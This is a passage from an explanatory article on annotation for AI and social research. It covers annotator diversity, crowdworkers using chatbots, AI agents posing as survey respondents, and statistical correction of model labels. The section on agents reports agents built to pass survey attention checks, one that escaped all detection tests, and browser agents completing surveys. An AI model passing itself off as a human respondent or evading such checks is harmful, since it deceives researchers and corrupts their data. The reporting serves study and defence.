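As a simple remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values rose from an average of 15 per cent to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one emphasising economic and physical security rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

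They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, at least twice the PRISM rate. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can compare different people's reactions to the same answers.

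Zhang and colleagues also retrained models on PRISM's prompts. Models retrained with the original replies did little better than chance at expressing a chosen set of values, while those retrained with the more varied replies succeeded about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. An AI judge both chose the preferred replies and graded the results, so the experiment shows that varied replies make preferences easier to learn, but it doesn't show how well a model would learn real people's preferences.

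### How much a person's background explains

Requesters who want varied opinions usually recruit by age, gender, ethnicity or country. This works only if those traits are related to how people label.

In one of the two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people in the United States rated 15 social media posts. Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants gave them 3.59. Based on the published figures, race accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings of these posts, while scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs account for about 26 per cent.

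More conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, so a single correction for conservative annotators would not work for both kinds of post.

Demographic traits look even less useful for predicting one person's answers. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict the toxicity labels of 5,002 annotators. Adding information about their age, gender, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions, and grouping annotators by these traits worked no better than grouping them at random. But the model already had examples of each person's labels, which would reflect any influence of their background.

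*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, addressed that objection using five datasets with 2,614 annotators, on subjects such as politeness and offensiveness. For annotators in the training data, giving the model their traits helped a little, and giving it their individual identities helped much more. For new annotators, neither helped noticeably. The traits had mostly helped with annotators whose combination of traits was unique, so they had served to identify individuals.

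These results are compatible with those of Sap and colleagues. Two groups can differ on average but overlap so much that a person's group is a poor guide to their rating. If ratings follow a bell curve, a Black participant picked at random from the 641 would have a higher offensiveness rating than a randomly picked white participant only about 58 per cent of the time.

Averages over a whole dataset can also hide large differences on a few items. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) examined eight safety datasets, including DICES and PRISM. Raters' demographic traits and the part of the world they came from, grouped by shared values, each explained about 5 per cent of the variation between raters on average. Yet the researchers estimated that roughly 10 per cent of items were likely to be labelled "safe" even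 though people from a particular cultural background would consider them unsafe.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for the kinds of text on which people differ. They analysed more than 205,000 labels in four collections of harmful language, considering both the annotators' characteristics and the wording of the posts. In two of the collections, no trait had a clear effect by itself, but combinations did. For instance, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In another collection, women tended to give higher ratings to posts containing slurs about prostitution.

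Annotators' traits matter most when the text concerns their group's own experience, and they predict little about how someone will rate an ordinary post. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that ideology was more strongly associated with labels on election posts than other traits were, although most associations were small. Who the annotator is may hardly matter on a task with firmer answers. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), differences between annotators accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 34 per cent for differences between questions.

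Even the combinations need checking in new data. When Maurer and colleagues split one collection's annotators into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In another collection, the best predictors were whether a person thought the post should be removed and whether they minded seeing it. Both questions are almost the same as asking whether the post is toxic, so they can't help a requester choose annotators in advance.

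### Prompting annotators to draw on their experience

A person's background may affect their labels only if the task brings it to mind. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested this with 104 people in the United States and Canada. They wrote 30 posts about immigration, religion and gender that people with different experiences might read differently.

Sixty participants first read a short story about a related dispute and discussed it with an AI interviewer, which asked about their own lives. A model turned each conversation into a first-person account that the participant could consult while labelling. The other 44 participants started labelling without these steps. Each person labelled ten posts.

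The interview raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 out of 5, spread the answers more widely and lowered agreement. Participants selected without regard to direct experience of the topic, or because they seemed to lack it, changed their answers more than those who had it. They often drew on parts of their lives that the recruitment questions had not covered, such as class or where they grew up.

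It is less clear that these labels are better. The interview may have led participants to think they should find harm, although a simple hint would probably make answers more alike. Each person also labelled each post only once, so the experiment can't show whether the extra variety would last a week. Having the same people label the posts again matters more than measuring how much they disagree, because guessing also produces variety.

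The interview group's median session was 7.6 minutes longer. At the study's pay of 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, the extra time costs about $2 to $2.50 per person, or 20 to 25 cents for each of the ten labels. A requester who reused the account for several hundred posts could reduce the extra cost to a cent or less per label.

### What it costs to keep minority views

If a group makes up 5 per cent of the annotators and the requester chooses five people at random for each item, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. No method of combining labels can recover an opinion that nobody gave. At 10 cents a label, extra random annotators are an expensive solution:

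| Annotators per item | Items with nobody from the group | Cost per item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | $0.50 |
| 10 | 60% | $1.00 |
| 20 | 36% | $2.00 |
| 59 | 5% | $5.90 |

Reserving places for members of the group is cheaper. Adding three of them to every item raises the cost per item from 50 to 80 cents, if they accept the same pay. But 1,000 items then need 3,000 labels from the group. If only 20 of the pool's 400 annotators belong to it, each must label 150 items, and their personal habits could easily be mistaken for the group's opinion.

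Requesters can also give more weight to labels from an under-represented group. Suppose the group makes up 20 per cent of a product's users but 5 per cent of its annotators. In a sample of 100 labels, each of the group's five labels would count four times and the others slightly less than once. The result represents the users better but is less precise, with about as much random error as 68 equally weighted labels. Weighting cannot correct for the group's absence on items that none of its members saw.

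Keeping every label instead of only the majority label takes almost no extra storage and lets later users combine the labels differently. But measuring the spread of opinion on a single item takes many labels. If 20 per cent of people find a post offensive, five random annotators will all call it inoffensive about a third of the time. With 100 annotators, the typical error in the estimated share falls to four percentage points, but labelling the item costs $10.

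A model of each annotator can fill some gaps by predicting how that person would have labelled items they didn't see. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found that models given the annotators' identities reflected disagreement better than models given only the text. This approach needs a good number of labels per person. The median annotator supplied 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. It also works badly for people whose labels weren't in the training data, so it suits a stable team or a product that learns from each user's choices.

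Such models let a requester choose a panel after collecting the labels. In "jury learning", the requester specifies who should sit on the panel and a model predicts the panel's verdict. Munir, Mah and colleagues cite a test in which changing the panel altered 14 per cent of toxicity decisions. Somebody still has to justify the choice of panel, and the predictions can be wrong for people on whom the model has little data.

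The other 86 per cent of decisions stayed the same, so it may be better to pay for extra annotators on only some items. Assigning 59 annotators to a tenth of the items and five to the rest would cost an average of $1.04 per item, compared with $5.90 if every item had 59. The difficulty is knowing which items need more annotators. Saakyan and colleagues found that AI models could help identify items on which cultures disagree, but the models did not reliably reproduce people's ratings.

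### When an operator needs one rule

Consistency is a good reason to want one label even where reasonable people disagree. A website, for example, must either leave a post up or take it down. If its moderators each followed their own opinions, identical posts would be treated differently depending on who saw them. A single published rule gives users fair notice and something to appeal to.

Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive labelling, which asks for annotators' own views, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply the requester's rule. In prescriptive work, an annotator who finds a post harmless should still mark it for removal if the rule forbids it. Disagreement in this kind of work usually means somebody has made a mistake or the rule needs clarifying, so it makes sense to train annotators to agree.

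A majority vote is only one possible rule for deciding whether to remove a post. Suppose leaving up a post that a reader finds harmful is four times as bad as removing one that the reader finds harmless. Removal is then the better choice once more than 20 per cent of readers would find the post harmful, because the two harms are equal at 20 per cent (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). A majority vote would leave up posts that 30 or 40 per cent of readers find harmful.

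Oesterling and colleagues suggest combining the majority's rules with those of smaller groups, so that the system flags anything that any one group considers unsafe. This protects people whom a majority would outvote. But each added group can only increase the number of flagged posts, and some people will lose material they value. Before choosing a rule, an operator who has kept the individual labels can estimate how many posts each rule would remove and who would have objected.

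## Contributors who answer with AI

Collecting labels from many people captures different views only if those people answer for themselves. A contributor can now paste a question into a chatbot and submit the result. Gold questions and attention checks catch many careless annotators, but a chatbot easily passes ordinary attention checks and gives fluent, relevant answers.

AI answers also resemble one another. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and suspected 46 of 199 participants of using AI. They asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 chose a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing. Only 1 of the other 153 participants chose a scientist, and most named relatives, friends and celebrities.

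This similarity makes collecting several labels per item less useful. Suppose five annotators answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80 per cent of the time, as is a chatbot. If all five work independently, their majority is right 94 per cent of the time. If two of them submit the same chatbot's answer, accuracy falls to 90 per cent. If three do, that answer decides the vote and accuracy is 80 per cent. The chatbot's answer decides the vote on about 16 per cent of items when 30 per cent of labels come from it, but on only about one item in 100,000 when 1 per cent do.

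### How common it is

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), the Swiss study that The Next Web cited when Mechanical Turk closed, used keystroke records and a classifier to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of workers' text summaries involved AI. Soon afterwards, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated 33 to 35 per cent for a similar task given to 168 people on Prolific. Summarising medical abstracts is slow for people and easy for a chatbot, so these figures are weak evidence about other tasks.

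Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked Prolific participants whether they had used AI to help with open-ended survey questions, and 34 per cent said they had. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, most of them did so only sometimes, and the most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

Neither figure measures the share of all crowd data that involves AI. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) came closer in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained ChatGPT histories and Prolific records from 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, covering 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT supplied part of an answer in 1.0 per cent of submissions, with no detectable increase over the period.

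Yet 68 per cent of these people had submitted AI-assisted work at least once. The two figures are compatible because the average participant had made about 1,750 submissions. Twenty-one people made 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

The 1 per cent figure may understate AI use because it covers only ChatGPT, and about three-quarters of the participants also used other chatbots. It may also overstate use among Prolific workers in general, because the participants used ChatGPT every week and probably rely on it more than the average worker does. Mistakes in classifying the conversations cannot have hidden much ChatGPT use, because participants sent it a message during only 1.76 per cent of submissions.

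Suspected AI use depends heavily on the platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Participants who admitted using AI, or whose copying and pasting suggested it, made up 4 of 50 on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Some of the Mechanical Turk answers may have come from scripts or organised groups, since 41 per cent of participants there had closely related internet addresses.

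### What researchers have noticed

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. The abstract reports this as "44% of respondents", but those 44 researchers are 28 per cent of everyone surveyed.

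It is also not a measure of prevalence. A researcher who noticed one suspicious answer among thousands counts the same as one who had to discard half a dataset. Those with over five years' experience were more likely to have seen AI answers, perhaps simply because they had run more studies. Researchers who were worried about the problem may also have been keener to take part. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey.)

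The abstract also makes researchers sound less prepared than they were. It says that half were unsure what precautions to take, but that figure refers to half of only ten people. Of the 44 who had seen AI answers, 41 had expected them and 31 had taken precautions.

### Agents that complete whole surveys

An AI agent can complete an entire survey by itself. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one to test the defences of online surveys. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, it passed nearly all the common checks and altered survey results. Westwood concludes in his abstract, reprinted in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

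Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a false identity on a platform that tracks devices and past behaviour. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Westwood showed what an agent can do, but finding out how many agents are on live platforms requires measurements there.

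Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that Prolific paid for. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16 per cent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Older scripted bots probably produced many of the flagged responses, because those answers were poor, whereas chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood noted that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders cannot test its detector.

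Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried their tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. The five best tests, which included checks on typing patterns, together flagged 2.4 per cent of these people. They also caught every commercial agent working from simple instructions. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms:

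| Platform | Respondents | Failed a test | Flagged by mistake (estimated share) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 39% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 26% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 20% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 18% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 15% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% | 10% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 4% |

The last column assumes that the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4 per cent of real people. A flag is weaker evidence that a respondent is an agent on a platform with few agents. Prolific's failure rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate, so all 12 of its flagged respondents may have been human. These estimates may be too low, because people at home can look things up and paste text in ways that supervised participants cannot.

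One AI agent escaped detection completely. Its designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. However, running the agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants received $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) take little comfort from this gap in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, because the cost of AI agents is falling so quickly.

### How AI answers change results

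The damage depends on how many AI answers there are and how much they differ from human ones. For an average, the error is

error = share of AI answers × (AI average − human average)

Sehgal and colleagues cite a projection in which 4.4 per cent AI assistance inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. If that result was a simple percentage, the AI and human answers must have differed by about 52 points. At 1 per cent assistance, the same difference would inflate the result by about half a point.

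In an experiment, AI answers that don't change with the treatment make its effect look smaller. Sehgal and colleagues cite another simulation in which 10 per cent AI assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, the same reduction as if a tenth of the participants had not reacted to the treatment.

Lower variety can be a problem even when each answer is good. In the Prolific summarising experiments, the summaries that the classifier attributed to AI scored 45.6 per cent for similarity to one another, compared with 27.1 per cent for the others. They also kept more of the important keywords (40 per cent against 31), so a requester who wanted good summaries might prefer them. But the task came from an earlier study of how people lose information when they retell something, and a chatbot's summaries cannot be used to study that.

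AI users may also hold different opinions from other people, which complicates removing them. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. Removing the flagged responses brought Mechanical Turk's average close to that of the in-person group, but this may not have made it more accurate, because some of the people removed may really have thought that using AI was fine.

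Models trained on other models' text can get worse, losing the rarer words and ideas that people supply. A developer who pays a specialist $90 an hour and receives a chatbot's answer is also paying for text that a model could already produce. The risk is especially high for languages with few contributors. Aya's Zulu data came from one person, and if that person had used a chatbot, there would have been no other contributor's Zulu to balance it.

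AI help matters least when the requester can check the answer and does not care who produced it, such as a company's address. Of 120 researchers who shared their views with Velutharambath and colleagues, 61 could accept AI for some purposes, most often polishing grammar, and only 14 said it was never acceptable. A complete ban can reduce diversity by discouraging people who need help writing in a second language. However, a requester who is happy with a chatbot's label can usually get it more cheaply by asking the model directly.

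### Warnings and obstacles

In their second Prolific experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the summarising task. Some saw a request to use their own words or a direct request not to use AI. Some also received the text as an image or found that they could not paste. The classifier's estimates of AI use were:

| | No obstacle | Text as an image | Pasting blocked |
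| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle cut AI use by over 40 per cent, while the vaguer request alone had no effect. But with the direct request, the summaries that the classifier labelled as human contained fewer keywords. Part of this drop may not be real, because undetected AI help could have raised the keyword counts in the other groups' summaries.

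Xu and Malkin also tried a direct request on Prolific, and the number of suspects fell from 4 of 50 to none of 50, too small a difference to rule out chance. The request had a clearer effect in tests of three browser agents in early 2026. It reduced the number of surveys Claude completed from 17 of 30 to none, and the number Perplexity's agent completed from 21 to 7. Gemini refused every time.

Asking contributors not to use AI takes a sentence or two, so it is worth doing whenever AI answers would be a problem. The request should be short and calm. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that drawing too much attention to AI can make participants suspicious and change how they behave.

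Blocking paste is harder to recommend. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants still used AI, and 29 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. The block also removes one of the best clues that an answer came from AI. Xu and Malkin advise requesters to allow pasting and record it.

### Identity checks and supervision

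Identity checks can make it harder to run many fake accounts, but they cannot show whether a verified person used a chatbot. Stronger checks, such as eye tracking or video monitoring, would reveal more. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry are the most likely to refuse such checks. A platform could then get more authentic answers, but from a narrower group of people.

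Face-to-face interviews almost eliminate the problem, and Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions as an online alternative. Both take staff time. If a supervisor earns twice as much as the participant and watches one person at a time, the wage bill triples. That expense may be sensible for a small study of how people reason, but it would be wasteful for labelling a million photographs.

### Detection and the decision to pay

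Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI answers, 28 relied on an AI-like writing style to spot them and 28 on unusually fast completion. Speed is a poor clue because copying text back and forth takes time. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. The suspected users did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67 per cent answered correctly, compared with 91 per cent of the others), perhaps because they used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest.

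Many contributors who use AI do not admit it. In the Prolific summarising experiment, only 11 of the 31 people identified by the most reliable signs admitted using AI. Treating every paste as proof, however, would wrongly flag some people, because people also paste text they wrote elsewhere. Rilla and colleagues found that 45 per cent of participants in one Prolific pilot copied or pasted something. Repeatedly copying questions and then pasting long outside passages is better evidence of AI use.

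Researchers penalise people on such evidence. Of the 44 researchers, 17 had rejected submissions and 7 had withheld payment. Yet workers who use AI on Prolific rarely face consequences. Sehgal and colleagues report that requesters there approved 99.6 per cent of AI-assisted submissions. They paid for all 60 that clearly broke a ban on AI and had a recorded payment decision. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers checks only open-ended questions, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short, fixed answers.

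A requester can instead pay everyone and leave doubtful answers out of the main analysis, then report whether including them changes the result. Xu and Malkin paid all their participants $1.25 for the short survey. If they had discarded the flagged responses, each remaining one would have cost $1.36 on Prolific and about $7.66 on Mechanical Turk, before fees. On a platform with few AI answers, paying everyone adds little to the cost and ensures that honest workers are paid even if their answers are wrongly flagged.

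Paying everyone does not deter heavy users of AI, but platforms are better placed than individual requesters to find them. Removing the 21 heaviest users from Sehgal's data would cut the share of assisted submissions from 1.0 to 0.4 per cent. A platform that combined evidence from hundreds of studies would not have to punish anyone for a single false alarm. It would still need to let people explain themselves, because someone who drafts every answer in a word processor could be wrongly flagged each time.

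## Labelling by AI models, alone and alongside people

To use an AI model as an annotator, a requester writes instructions, as for a person, and may add some correctly labelled examples. A program sends each item with these instructions in a new conversation, so that earlier items can't influence the answer. A model may label the same item differently each time, so some requesters run every item several times and take a majority vote. Requesters then compare the model's labels with people's labels for a sample of the same items. That sample must not include the examples in the instructions, because the model was given those answers.

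### Comparisons with people

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) is an early systematic comparison of Mechanical Turk workers with gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model that is now long obsolete. Both received the same instructions for sorting 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and similar categories. ChatGPT was more accurate on most tasks, by about 25 percentage points on average. Each of its labels cost less than 0.3 cents, about a thirtieth of the price of a worker's.

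Such results depend on which labels count as correct. Gilardi and colleagues used labels from trained political science students, and only for texts on which two students agreed. The students agreed about 79 per cent of the time, so the comparison left out many of the hardest texts. Judging the model against crowd labels would have been worse, because its correct answers would have counted as errors whenever the crowd was wrong.

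*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared four sources of labels for German restaurant reviews. Annotators found each opinion in a sentence, labelled it positive, negative or neutral, chose a category such as food or service, and marked the words it referred to. Three crowdworkers and three students labelled each of 1,000 sentences. Gemma 3, a model anyone can download and run, was given 30 examples and labelled every sentence five times. An expert corrected an existing set of labels.

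The researchers trained other models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 different sentences. Two experts had labelled those sentences separately and settled their differences by discussion. The scores below, out of 100, reward a model for finding the experts' labels and penalise it for adding wrong ones:

| | Crowdworkers | Students | Gemma 3 | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between annotators or runs | 32 | 51 | 90 | – |
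| Score of a Llama model trained on the labels | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| Score of an older T5 model trained on them | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |

Gemma's runs agreed with one another far more than the students did, but the students' labels produced the better Llama model. The expert's labels worked best for both models, perhaps partly because experts also made the reference labels and shared their conventions about where a phrase begins and ends. On an easier version of the task, which didn't require marking words, Llama scored between 84.9 and 86.4 whoever supplied the labels.

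A model can be much cheaper than a crowd or only somewhat cheaper, depending on the model. Three crowd labels for each sentence cost £0.41 in total, including fees. Donhauser and colleagues estimated that running Gemma cost at most a quarter of a US cent per sentence, while GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would have cost about 36 cents.

Hartmann's study of the pronoun "they" also tested more than 40 model set-ups, using Hartmann's own labels as the reference. The best model, Kimi K3, matched these labels on 94.5 per cent of the comments, compared with 86.2 per cent for the human majority vote. One student scored 95.7 per cent, compared with 89.9 per cent for the best model on the same comments. Each person labelled only 48 comments, so the student's lead amounts to about three comments.

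A colleague of Hartmann's also labelled the data, and the kappa between the two linguists was 0.83. If the three categories were equally common, they agreed on about 89 per cent of the comments. Kimi K3 therefore matched Hartmann more often than the colleague did, and the highest scores may partly reflect how well an annotator followed Hartmann's conventions. Hartmann had also left out comments that were truly ambiguous.

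The best model did worse when "they" meant one particular person than when it was plural, whereas people handled both about equally well. People had more trouble than the models with a flaw in the instructions, which listed "everyone" and "no one" as plural but also said that statements about all members of a group were generic. The models tended to apply the list as written, while many people followed the general rule and lost points. However, people's comments helped Hartmann find the flaw and revise the categories.

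### Shared mistakes and a narrower range of opinion

Five runs of one model mostly repeat the same mistakes, so taking a vote among them does little to improve accuracy. When set to low randomness, the model Gilardi tested gave the same label in two runs for 97 per cent of texts, but its accuracy on the relevance tasks ranged from 59 to 83 per cent.

A panel of different models is better than repeated runs of one, but it can't replace the same number of independent annotators. Gandhi and Strubell warn that models trained on similar data may share biases, which makes their agreement misleadingly high. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that leading models disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. Models can disagree this often and still share biases. If two models are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are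 unrelated, one will be right and the other wrong on 42 per cent of questions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so less disagreement than that suggests that their mistakes overlap.

Models' answers also cover a narrower range of opinion than people's do, as the five-country survey described earlier found. This matters little for questions with a firm answer or for applying a website's published rule. But if the requester wants to know how many people find a joke offensive, collecting many labels from models is a poor substitute for asking people.

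### When the choice of model changes a study's conclusion

Even an accurate model can mislead if its mistakes fall more heavily on one group than another. Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 patient records for a drug that increased the risk of a side effect. Three imaginary annotators read the records:

| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
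| Missed side effects mainly among patients on the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Missed side effects mainly among the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth. The other two were almost equally accurate but gave opposite impressions of the drug's safety.

Something similar happened with real data. Yang and Wang had eight models re-mark pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. Trained human markers' scores had given an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The models' figures can't all be right, though the human figure may not be exactly right either. In a study of Russian state television, some models' labels supported the original finding that officials tended to get credit for good economic news, while other models' labels pointed to the opposite pattern, in which officials took the blame for bad news.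 *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) also reports that switching models changed a political study's estimates.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a study's conclusion changes when model labels replace human ones. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks from published social science. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, with human labels and again with model labels, and counted a change in the conclusion as an error.

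GPT-4o found a difference in 26 per cent of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed the difference in 32 per cent of cases and reversed its direction in another 4 per cent. Its error rate was 31 per cent when the two kinds of case were weighted equally. The smallest models had an error rate of about 50 per cent, hardly better than the 53 per cent for random labels.

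A dishonest researcher could do far more damage by trying different models and prompts until one gave the desired answer. Baumann and colleagues found that at least one combination produced a false finding for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference. Allowing only the seven best models reduced this to 70 per cent. Researchers can also manipulate human labels by changing the instructions or how they recruit labellers, but each attempt costs much more.

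The 31 per cent figure includes changed conclusions where a result only barely crossed the usual threshold of statistical significance. It also depends on treating the human labels as correct after removing items on which annotators disagreed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better, since larger and more capable models made fewer errors. But even very accurate labels sometimes led to wrong conclusions, and detailed instructions and examples helped only slightly.

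Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the model, prompt and statistical test in advance and report every combination they try. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the plan for a model that researchers cannot yet try. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that commercial models may change without notice, so keeping a copy of the model helps others repeat the work. None of these steps makes the labels correct, so researchers also need some labels from people.

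### Sending uncertain items to people

Models can label everything and send people only the doubtful items. *CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this in rounds. A language model labels all the items, and smaller models trained on its output look for likely mistakes. The system uses gold questions to estimate each source's reliability, then combines the labels and calculates a confidence level for each result. It sends people a varied selection of the least certain items.

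A language model working alone labelled posts from disasters with 76.9 per cent accuracy. After 11 rounds of labelling, three of them by people, accuracy reached 89.4 per cent. People labelled 15 per cent of the items, which cost $8.10 of the $12.43 total.

The selection worked well at finding wrong labels. Each human round covered 5 per cent of the items and raised accuracy by nearly 3 percentage points, so more than half of the selected items must have been mislabelled. In a random selection, 14 to 21 per cent would have been mislabelled.

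However, this method can't find mistakes that the models make with high confidence. If they all label foxes as dogs with 99 per cent confidence, no person will check the foxes. On a harder task, judging the severity of damage, the same share of human labels left accuracy at only 66 per cent. The doubtful items also give a poor estimate of how often the models are wrong overall. To measure that, the requester needs a random sample, or at least one in which every item had a known chance of selection.

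### Correcting model labels with a random sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how a small sample of human labels can correct an estimate based on many model labels. The method needs no assumptions about how good the model is.

Suppose a model marks 30 per cent of 100,000 posts as toxic. People label a random sample of 500 posts and mark 140 of them (28 per cent) as toxic, while the model marked 160 of the same posts (32 per cent). People therefore marked 4 percentage points fewer, and the requester applies this correction to the full set:

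corrected estimate = 30% + (28% − 32%) = 26%

The human-labelled sample alone would have given an estimate of 28 per cent. By chance, the sample had a slightly higher share of posts that the model labelled toxic than the full set did (32 per cent against 30), and the method adjusts for this.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the corrected estimate:

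V = (variance of the model's labels / N) + (variance of the human–model difference / n)

Here N is the number of posts with only model labels and n is the number that people also labelled. Suppose the model marked 35 of the 500 posts as toxic when people didn't, and missed 15 that people did mark. The two variances are then about 0.21 and 0.098, so V = 0.21/100,000 + 0.098/500. The second part makes up 99 per cent of the total, which is why more human labels help and more model labels hardly do:

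| Model labels | Human labels | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 500 | 1.41 points |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 1.40 points |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.72 points |

With 500 human labels, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 23 to 29 per cent. Treating the model's labels as correct would have given a much narrower but wrong interval of 29.7 to 30.3 per cent.

Without the model, the requester would need about 1,000 human labels for the same precision, 500 more than with it. Whether the model saves money depends on prices. At a quarter of a cent each, 100,000 model labels cost $250. If human labels cost 10 cents each, the extra 500 cost only $50, so the requester should use the model only if every post needs a label anyway. Running the model on just 10,000 posts would cost $25 and raise the standard error only to 1.48 points. If the human labels came from specialists at $5 each,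 500 of them plus the 10,000 model labels would cost $2,525, compared with about $4,500 for equally precise human labels alone.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's labels a weight, which falls towards zero if they are uninformative. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that, with plenty of model labels, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In the toxicity example the correlation is about 0.77, so about 59 per cent fewer human labels are needed. Keeping the model's probabilities can also affect precision, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026). A plain "toxic" label doesn't distinguish a post that the model rated 55 per cent likely to be toxic from one it rated 99 per cent likely.

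The model's labels can make the estimate worse if they are nearly unrelated to the human ones. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for data following a bell curve, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That threshold is 0.04 with 500 human labels and 0.21 with 25.

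Results from hypothesis tests are less encouraging. Baumann and colleagues tried two related correction methods, which greatly reduced false findings but missed many more real differences than uncorrected labels did. On average, using the human labels alone worked better. With a thousand human labels, the overall error rate fell to about 20 per cent. Many of the tasks were difficult for the models, so their labels may have added little information. A requester can run a pilot to check whether model labels add information before paying for a full set.

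The correction also applies only to the overall figure. It doesn't show which posts have wrong labels, and it may be wrong for some groups. If 5 per cent of the posts are in one dialect, the sample will contain only about 25 posts in that dialect. The standard error for that group would be around 6 points, too large to tell whether the model treats the dialect's speakers fairly.

### What requesters still buy human labels for

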